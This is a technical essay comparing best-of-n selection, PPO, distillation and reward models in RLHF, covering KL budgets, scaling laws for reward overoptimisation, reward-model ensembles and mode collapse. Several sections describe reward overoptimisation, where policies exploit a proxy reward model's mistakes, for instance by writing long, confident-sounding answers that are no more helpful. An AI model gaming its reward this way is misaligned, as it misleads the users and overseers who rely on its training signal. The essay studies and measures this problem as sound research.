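Bhatnagar measured how many samples from a starting model are needed to match one sample from a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL). He used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, and a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to such models. The reward came from a program that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Because a program can check the answer, the experiment is better evidence about coverage than about reward models that learn human preferences.

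The test used 398 new prompts. For best-of-16, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, estimated how likely each image was to match the prompt. An image counted as correct if two other automatic judges both passed it.

| | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One image from the starting model | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16 from the starting model | 58.8% |
| One image from the RL model | 68.0% |
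| Best-of-16 from the starting model, perfect selector | 75.6% |
| Best-of-16 from the RL model | 77.8% |

Before rounding, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind a single RL image. Across all prompts, the main obstacle was selecting a correct image, since the sixteen images included one more often than a single RL image was correct. The last row shows that selection also helps after RL, so developers can use a scorer both in training and at test time.

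The average combines 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, with 319 that did not. When people compared the selected images with RL images in two checks, best-of-16 was 37 and 39 points behind on the position prompts and about 2 points ahead on the others in both checks. Coverage was clearly part of the problem with positions, because a person who looked through eight images from the starting model found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, whereas one RL image was correct for 92%.

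With up to 128 tries per prompt, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 3 that the RL model did not. Bhatnagar then gave the starting model 1,024 tries at each of the 20. It solved 10, so RL had made rare successes common on those prompts. The starting model may be unable to solve the other ten, but zero successes in 1,024 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Eight of those ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

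The study is an imperfect version of the control because its selector was different from the reward that trained the RL model. Bhatnagar also used that reward as the selector on the 258 prompts whose objects it could recognise. Best-of-16 was correct on 43.2% of them, compared with 54.6% for a single image from the RL model, so the reward was more useful in training than at test time. However, the test prompts shared their templates with the RL training prompts, which made it easier for the RL model to transfer what it had learned.

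The choice of judge also affected the result. Over all prompts, people rated best-of-16 behind RL by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in the other. On the images from the first check, a judge that worked like the RL reward put best-of-16 behind by 10.8 points, while one that worked like the selector put it ahead by 0.5. Each of these two judges favoured the method that had optimised for a similar scorer. Kirk and colleagues' GPT-4 judge was unlike their reward model, but their reward-model judge for the OPT experiments could have had the same bias.

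Reinforcement learning can also reduce coverage. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests that a program passed as the reward. On a set of competition problems, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Since running the tests identifies a correct program, best-of-128 from the original model would have beaten best-of-128 from the trained one. Which method looks better can thus depend on how many samples a developer draws.

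### Does the reward model do the work?

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) propose in *SuperHF* that the reward model, not PPO, is what makes RLHF generalise well, because the reward model extends human feedback to a wider range of text. They suggest that PPO may be unnecessary.

SuperHF replaces PPO with repeated selection and imitation. It samples a batch of responses, typically sixteen, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It then takes one supervised training step towards that response, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and repeats the process with the updated model.

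"SuperHF: Supervised Iterative Learning from Human Feedback" compares SuperHF with PPO and best-of-16, using models built on LLaMA 7B. Answers to about 1,000 held-out questions were scored by a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the first. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF scored highest, followed by PPO and then best-of-16. When it started from plain LLaMA, SuperHF raised the score significantly but PPO did not. SuperHF was also much more stable across training settings, with 85% of its runs raising the reward, compared with 15% for PPO. However, SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

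SuperHF's results are good evidence that PPO is replaceable, but weaker evidence about generalisation. The test questions came from the same five datasets as the training questions. The two reward models usually gave similar scores, so scoring with the second would not have revealed many of the first one's mistakes. SuperHF still changes the language model's weights, so its success does not show that selection alone is enough.

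In their broadest test, Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare eight models. The model trained with SuperHF starting from the instruction-tuned model got the highest overall rating, and both PPO models did badly. But in direct comparisons, that SuperHF model lost to a model fine-tuned only on the responses people had preferred. The winning model was trained without a reward model, which fits poorly with the claim that the reward model is the crucial part.

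The choice of optimiser still affects calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, PPO raised the instruction-tuned model's squared calibration error from 0.0081 to 0.0102, while SuperHF lowered it to 0.0050 with the same kind of reward. But a policy can lose its variety without PPO, since SuperHF collapsed to very similar responses when trained without its KL penalty.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why a separate reward model should help. The reward model learns from human comparisons that could train the policy directly, as in DPO. Passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of scoring functions.

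In practice, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO throughout so that the optimiser could not explain any difference between them. One version learned directly from the human comparisons. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and used the best and worst as a training pair. The second version had a clearly higher win rate when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of this training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, with no new human data.

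Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the reward-model version hardly helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make optimisation easier. They also trained everything on comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries. The reward-model version then only roughly matched ordinary DPO when it started from the SFT model, but a round of it on top of the DPO policy still improved results. More varied training data for the reward model therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

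They also used best-of-n to test the reward models themselves. An ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole summary, but one can also derive a score from a policy's word probabilities, as DPO does implicitly. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human comparisons best and selected the best summaries from both the SFT model and the DPO policy. As $n$ grew, the reward models' ranking by best-of-n performance came to match their ranking on the held-out comparisons exactly.

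They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training would then find a good reward model more easily than a good policy, and reinforcement learning would only have to search among policies that suit a simple reward model. In support, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well in best-of-n as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

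These experiments support using a reward model, but not the stronger claim that it explains RLHF's performance on unfamiliar inputs. Swamy and colleagues call summaries "out-of-distribution" when they come from a different source than those in the human comparisons, but the posts still come from Reddit. The experiments also had no PPO condition. The results do show that a reward model can remain useful when the writer of the summaries changes, which both best-of-n and PPO require.

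### Putting best-of-n selection into the weights

A closer control would use the reward model only in training, as PPO does, but aim for the best-of-n distribution. Best-of-n distillation does this by training a policy to produce in one sample what selection would produce from $n$. With such a policy as a fourth condition, the comparison becomes

$$M_{\text{PPO}} - M_{\text{SFT}} = (M_{\text{BoN}} - M_{\text{SFT}}) + (M_{\text{distilled}} - M_{\text{BoN}}) + (M_{\text{PPO}} - M_{\text{distilled}}).$$

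On familiar inputs, the middle bracketed term measures the loss from imitation. On unfamiliar inputs, it also includes any failure to transfer. The last term compares two policies that each answer with one sample, without the reward model at test time. This removes two of the disadvantages PPO had in the original comparison.

The simplest form of distillation is supervised training on selected responses. Gui and colleagues tried this with best-of-8 samples and found only a marginal improvement over the starting model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight. It trains the policy to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the best and worst responses by the amount that exact best-of-n selection would, which on average is

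$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

or about 18 nats at $n = 8$. This target alone is not enough, because a policy can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the supervised loss on the best response.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The divergence from best-of-n to the policy is large if the policy rarely produces responses that best-of-n often returns, and the divergence from the policy to best-of-n is large if the policy produces responses that best-of-n rarely returns.

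According to *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), BOND repeatedly distils best-of-2 from a moving reference policy instead of imitating a large $n$ in one step. The better of two best-of-2 samples is the best of four original samples, so four perfect rounds would reach best-of-16. In practice, each round introduces errors, which can accumulate.

The variational method instead estimates where each response's score falls among the starting model's scores and updates the policy accordingly. The formula for the best-of-n distribution shows why that is useful. Writing $F(y)$ again for a response's quantile,

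$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log F(y)] - \log n.$$

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log F(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

which is the RLHF objective with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, or 0.067 at $n = 16$. The new reward barely distinguishes a response at the 90th percentile (−0.1) from the best one (0), but it heavily penalises one at the 1st percentile (−4.6).

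With this reward, PPO can therefore have exactly the same target distribution as best-of-n. Comparing it with PPO trained on the raw scores would show how much of the difference between best-of-n and ordinary PPO comes from their different targets. Any remaining difference between best-of-n and PPO with this reward would come from training the selection into the weights.

There is little evidence so far on how distillation compares with PPO. Gui and colleagues found that DPO and IPO needed much longer responses to match BoNBoN's win rate, but they did not test PPO. They also found, as Swamy and colleagues had, that DPO and IPO did better when trained on the best and worst of the model's own samples than on the original comparisons. They suggest that the usual advantage of methods that sample during training may be artificial, but leave a direct test to future work. The same reward model supplied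 the preferences and determined the win rates, so the experiment could not detect responses that exploited the reward model's mistakes.

Sessa and colleagues report that BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks when they trained Google's Gemma models. This makes distillation a serious alternative to the usual methods, but the benchmark lead doesn't show how much of the gain came from the target and how much from the optimiser. To separate the two, researchers would need to train the distilled and PPO policies with the same starting model, reward model and prompts, then test both on unfamiliar inputs.

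## How far best-of-n and PPO move from the starting model

Subtracting one condition's result from another's assumes that best-of-n and PPO optimised the reward to about the same degree. Kirk and colleagues compared one setting of each, and the two policies ended at very different distances from the SFT model.

### The mismatch in the main experiment

Best-of-16's KL divergence from the model it samples is at most 1.84 nats. Kirk and colleagues plot PPO's KL divergence during training on an axis that runs to 15. They don't give a final value, but the range suggests that the divergence passed 10 at some point in the run. The table shows how many samples best-of-n would need to reach a divergence that large.

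| KL from the sampled model (nats) | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.84 | 16 |
| 5 | about 400 |
| 10 | about 60,000 |
| 15 | about 8.9 million |

Even these numbers are too low if some responses repeat, because the KL formula gives an upper bound. The computing required quickly becomes prohibitive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, although the model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

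The 1.84 nats figure also leaves out the effect of temperature. Kirk and colleagues drew the sixteen candidates at temperature 0.7, so the formula gives the distance from the SFT model at that temperature. The distance from the SFT model at temperature 1 is probably larger, and it depends on the model's output distribution.

Suppose one possible next word has a probability of 40% and sixty others have 1% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the first word's probability to 76%, a divergence of 0.27 nats for a single word. Ten such choices in a summary would add 2.7 nats before any selection, which is more than best-of-16 adds. If there were instead three possible next words, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence would be only 0.01 nats per word. The temperature may therefore have closed much of the gap in KL between best-of-16 and PPO, or almost none of it, but whatever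 movement it caused is unrelated to the reward model.

### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

Stopping PPO early, at 1.84 nats, would match the divergence of best-of-16, but PPO and best-of-n get different amounts of improvement from the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues measured this in an artificial setting where the true reward was known. They replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and evaluated the results with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the PPO runs.

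In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the policy kept optimising the proxy. This is overoptimisation, which can be hard to notice from the training curves alone. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs that seem to be going well because the training reward keeps rising, while the policy learns to write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

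$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 6 nats) and found that it also held at $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The RL formula is less reliable very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

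Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. RL peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is 7.4 times as large. RL therefore declines more gradually after its peak.

The next table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n, $\alpha = 0.6$ for RL and $\beta = 0.2$ for both.

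| KL (nats) | Best-of-n, gold score | RL, gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 55 | −3.5 | 1.48 (peak) |

A comparison at equal KL can favour either method, depending on the KL chosen. Best-of-n looks better at 1.84 nats, and RL looks better at 25. However, nobody could run best-of-n at 25 nats, because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

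The real experiments followed the same general pattern, with RL needing far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

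They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise, because a policy can move in directions that don't affect the reward. Suppose PPO settles on an opening phrase that the SFT model used in one summary out of a hundred. Always using that phrase adds 4.6 nats, more than the total for best-of-64, even if it makes no difference to the score. Conversely, dropping a habit that appears in half of the outputs can add as little as 0.69 nats, though readers would notice the change at once.

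### What the extra KL consists of

The extra KL probably comes from PPO itself and not from the objective it pursues. If the scores of the SFT model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. Its divergence is $s^2/2\beta^2$, so

$$\text{gain in score} = s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

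This is one reason to plot results against the square root of KL. At 1.84 nats, the RLHF optimum gains 1.92 standard deviations, while the best of sixteen draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The RLHF optimum is therefore only slightly more efficient than best-of-n.

That advantage holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. For any given KL, the policy with the highest average score is a reweighting of the same exponential form. If a PPO policy scores lower on the proxy than best-of-n at the same KL, it must have moved further from the starting model than its score required.

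The proxy score is a better measure of how hard each method has optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and RL looked much more alike, though not identical. RL at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but later peaked at a higher gold score. Matching the two policies by their average reward-model score would therefore reduce, but not remove, the problem in Kirk and colleagues' comparison.

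Gao and colleagues also suggest what the two coefficients mean. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy then improves the true score by only 1 point on average, because half of the apparent gain is noise. They attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to this effect. Such noise can slow improvement but can't make the true score fall. They attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

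For both methods, $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score that RL could reach at a given KL but did not change the gold score at that KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

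### Later scaling laws

The RL formula also describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimisation is therefore not specific to PPO. Correcting for length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not prevent win rate from declining.

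*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes a single law for best-of-n and "policy tilting", which reweights the starting model's distribution towards high-scoring responses. If $M$ is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and $K$ is the divergence that the policy may use, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The benefit of moving further from the starting model grows with the square root of KL until the training data becomes the limit. Because the law uses the logarithm of $M$, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats times an unknown constant. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

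Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for best-of-n and RL, while this paper fits both of its methods well with one. The results are compatible because tilting directly targets a reweighted distribution, whereas PPO makes many small weight updates. This is consistent with the view that PPO's extra KL comes from how it reaches its policy. However, the newer formula describes a plateau where the older curves fall, so it is less informative about how much damage overoptimisation can do.

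### The order and the size of scores

Because PPO depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, the same reward model can drive it more or less strongly.

The table shows what happens in the earlier example when the scores of answers A, B and C double from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4.

| | SFT model | Best-of-4, either set of scores | RL optimum, scores 0, 1, 2 | RL optimum, scores 0, 2, 4 |
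|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| KL from SFT model (nats) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The RL columns use a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so it moves the RL optimum from one side of best-of-4 to the other, even though the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order.

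This makes it hard to compare values of $\beta$ between experiments. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their PPO runs, as Kirk and colleagues had, but the optimisation is equally strong only if the reward models' scores have the same spread. In the bell-curve model with $\beta = 0.05$, the exact optimum is 50 nats from the SFT model if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 200 nats away if they have a standard deviation of 1. A PPO run that ends much closer to the SFT model than this has not reached the optimum, even if its reward has levelled off.

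The spread of reward scores depends partly on how consistent the labellers were. The gap between two responses' scores should be 1.1 points if 75% of people prefer one of them, and 2.2 if 90% do. Noisier labels therefore produce smaller gaps. With the same $\beta$, smaller gaps bring PPO's target closer to the SFT model but don't change best-of-n's KL.

The spread of scores can also differ from one prompt to another. In the three-answer example, if the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, a step of plain gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to

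$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, these values are −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. If the scores for another prompt are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, every value is ten times smaller, so that prompt has much less influence on the update. Best-of-4 would treat the two prompts identically.

A reward model can rank responses well and still work poorly for training. According to Malik and colleagues, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's performance in RLHF depends on both its accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's outputs for a prompt.

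Developers can remove part of this effect by normalising the scores. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, sampled several responses per prompt, subtracted the mean score from each score and divided by the standard deviation. This turns both 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0.1, 0.2 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter, so 0, 1, 10 becomes −0.82, −0.59, 1.41.

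Multiplying the scores for all prompts by the same number may matter less in training than the formula for the optimum suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that Adam, which they used to update the weights, adjusts for the overall scale of the loss. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so rescaling the rewards probably would not have changed the result. With a penalty, the scale matters because it determines how much reward the policy gives up to stay close to the SFT model.

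### Better selection does not always mean better training

Whether best-of-n or PPO performs better can vary across tasks, and a reward model that improves one does not reliably improve the other by a similar amount. This suggests that the two methods do not simply extract the same information from a reward model.

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 performed best on summarisation, as it had with WebGPT, while PPO performed best on instruction following with the AlpacaFarm models. AlpacaFarm had found that methods using human feedback, including PPO, generally did better than SFT on one evaluation set. Under Gao and colleagues' curves, either best-of-n or PPO can do better depending on where each policy stops, so these results don't necessarily mean that best-of-n is better suited to summarisation and PPO to instruction following.

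Hou and colleagues compared the gains directly by training GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled between 1 and 16 responses per prompt during PPO. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The SFT model's average was 45.6.

| Responses per prompt in training | PPO, 9B reward model | PPO, 32B reward model |
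|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| 16 | 48.5 | 49.6 |

The larger reward model and more responses both helped, but PPO produced considerably less improvement than best-of-n with the same reward models. PPO's training reward also kept rising after its benchmark scores had mostly levelled off. Hou and colleagues suggest that noise in the reward model or weaknesses in the training method may be responsible.

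The comparison is indirect because $N$ means different things for best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n, $N$ is the number of answers the model writes for each test question. In PPO, it is the number of answers per training prompt, and the finished policy writes only one answer to each test question. Raising $N$ from 4 to 16 gives best-of-n twelve more chances to answer each test question correctly, but gives PPO only a better estimate of which updates to make. A smaller gain for PPO is therefore unsurprising, and doesn't by itself show that PPO learned little from the reward model.

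With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, RL raised the average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less from the same reward model. Measuring the optimiser's contribution in a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore overestimate it for a larger one.

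Hou and colleagues provide further evidence against using KL to measure strength. GRPO moved much further from the SFT model than PPO did and made responses longer, but with 16 responses and the larger reward model, the two averaged 49.5 and 49.6 on the four benchmarks.

In Malik and colleagues' experiment, reward models' benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well, but PPO results levelled off early as those scores rose. PPO started from an SFT model that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. With every reasonably good reward model that suited the policy, it reached about the same level as a comparable DPO model, which scored 60.3. These reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, so large differences between them had little effect on the trained policy.

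If researchers switched from a reward model near the bottom of that range to one near the top, best-of-n would probably improve while PPO stayed about the same. When they subtracted best-of-n's gain from PPO's, they would then attribute less of PPO's gain to the optimiser.

PPO may look more stable than it is because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. This is a reasonable way to find out how useful a reward model can be, but it leaves out the later part of any run that overoptimised. Best-of-16 involved no choice of stopping point. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not fix the poor results with reward models from a different line of models than the policy, so one badly chosen setting was not the only cause.

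### Reward-model ensembles under both methods

Coste and colleagues tested whether the same remedy for overoptimisation works for both best-of-n and PPO. They used Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. In half the experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

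Their remedy was to train five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combine the scores. They tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}.$$

Suppose three reward models score one response 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0, and another 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8. The first response has the higher average, 3.03 against 2.70, because one model scores it too high. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second response higher, 2.6 against 2.0. Applying the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ also ranks the second higher, 2.70 against 2.07.

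For best-of-n, the two cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples. Averaging prevented it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it and hardly changed performance. With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered performance substantially.

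The experiment shows that a reward model that looks safe under best-of-n at any practical $n$ may not be safe under PPO. It does not show that PPO is better at exploiting reward models, because best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats while the PPO plots extend to a KL of 150, and Coste and colleagues calculated the divergence differently for the two methods. With further optimisation, best-of-n might also have exploited the ensemble.

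The result also complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to stopping early. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a small penalty and an ensemble together prevented a decline that neither prevented alone. Perhaps the penalty kept the policy in a region where at least one of the five reward models still gave sensible scores. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so they probably share mistakes that no rule for combining their scores can correct.

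### Comparing curves instead of single points

Researchers can partly address the mismatch by testing best-of-n at many values of $n$ and PPO at many checkpoints. They can then plot a curve for each method, showing judged quality against the average reward-model score and, separately, against KL.

The best-of-n curve needs no samples beyond those for the largest $n$. Gao and colleagues reused one pool of samples for every smaller $n$, as Bhatnagar did with images, using a method from WebGPT. Rank the $N$ responses to a prompt from worst to best by reward-model score, and let $g_i$ be the judged quality of the response at rank $i$. The expected quality of best-of-n is

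$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i.$$

Each weight is the probability that response $i$ is the highest-ranked in a random group of $n$. With four responses and $n = 2$, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Most of the extra work is judging, because GPT-4 would have to evaluate all sixteen responses to a prompt instead of only the selected one.

Researchers can get weaker PPO policies just by saving checkpoints during training. Early checkpoints are particularly useful because best-of-n can reach the same KL. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, a run that reaches 12 nats after 250 steps would pass 1.84 nats at about step 100. Using an early checkpoint takes much less compute than making best-of-n stronger by drawing 60,000 samples per prompt.

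Kirk and colleagues already published parts of both curves. For the OPT models, they tested best-of-n at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 samples, which covers KL divergences from 0.19 to 2.50 nats. For LLaMA's PPO run, they plotted the KL divergence and the average reward-model score throughout training. Completing the curves would require GPT-4's judgements of a few PPO checkpoints and the average reward-model score of best-of-16.

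If the best-of-n and PPO curves coincide when quality is plotted against reward-model score, the original single points probably differed because one method had optimized more strongly than the other. If PPO's quality is lower at every matched score, its training has found responses that the reward model overrates more than the ones best-of-n selects. However, a fully trained PPO policy may score higher than best-of-n can reach, which would leave no best-of-n result to compare it with.

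## Whether diversity is lost to the reward model or to the optimiser

PPO can reduce variety because the optimum of the RLHF objective is itself narrow, so that any method reaching it would lose variety too, or because the optimiser ends up somewhere narrower than the optimum. If $D$ is a diversity score and $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum of the objective, then

$$D_{\text{PPO}} - D_{\text{SFT}} = \big(D_{\pi^*} - D_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \big(D_{\text{PPO}} - D_{\pi^*}\big).$$

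The change from the SFT model to the optimum comes from the objective, and the rest is the optimiser's error. The subtraction with best-of-n has the same form, but the optimum can be far narrower than best-of-n, so the two are not interchangeable.

### When the optimum is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, reinforcement learning would often produce a policy with little variety even with unlimited compute and perfect optimisation.

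Their argument compares the probabilities of two responses under the optimum. The normalising total cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With a weak penalty, a small difference in score produces a very large difference in probability. Suppose the SFT model gives two responses equally often and one scores 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring response is more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other under the optimal policy.

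Kirk and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response only about 7 times as probable. But if a reward model predicts that 75% of people will prefer one summary to another, it scores that summary 1.1 points higher, and the factor is over three billion. The optimal policy would almost never produce the other summary, even though a quarter of readers might prefer it.

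The formula does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, so even the small OPT policies' reward models, which were no better than chance, could have given PPO a narrow target.

The formula gives a different result when responses have equal scores, as correct answers do when a program checks them. If the SFT model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, but by that definition the SFT model had already collapsed. The optimum removes wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, so it cannot explain a loss of variety among correct answers during reinforcement learning.

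When a rarer response has the higher score, $\beta$ decides which of the two is more common. They are equally probable at

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_0(y_1) - \log \pi_0(y_2)}.$$

In one simulation, the common response scored 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the starting model. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.132$, and the trained policy did switch from favouring the common response at $\beta = 0.15$ to favouring the rare one at $\beta = 0.10$. In this example the optimum is most varied at 0.132, so its variety need not rise steadily with the penalty.

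Comparing responses in pairs ignores how many responses there are. A Reddit post might have thousands of possible summaries that score within a few hundredths of the best one. Summaries from the optimal policy would then still vary in wording, though perhaps not in style, and we can't tell from $\beta$ alone which kind of variety would survive.

GX-Chen and colleagues ran only one test with a learned reward model for text, and they found a small effect. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method, to train the open model Qwen3-1.7B to answer chat prompts. Diversity of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.192. Diversity of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.88.

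They then changed the rewards so that the optimum would give equal probability to every response above a score threshold. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose to between 4.14 and 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty, but diversity of meaning did not improve. If a narrow optimum had caused the loss, widening it should have improved both measures.

### What best-of-n can show about the optimum

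If best-of-n produces less varied outputs than the SFT model at the same temperature, selection by the reward model is responsible, because it is the only difference between the two. If best-of-n keeps its variety, we can conclude much less, because it optimises for reward only weakly.

Suppose the SFT model writes two summaries equally often, one at the 90th percentile of the reward model's scores and one at the 99th. Best-of-16 makes the higher-scoring summary about 4 times as probable as the other. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ makes it about a billion times as probable as the other.

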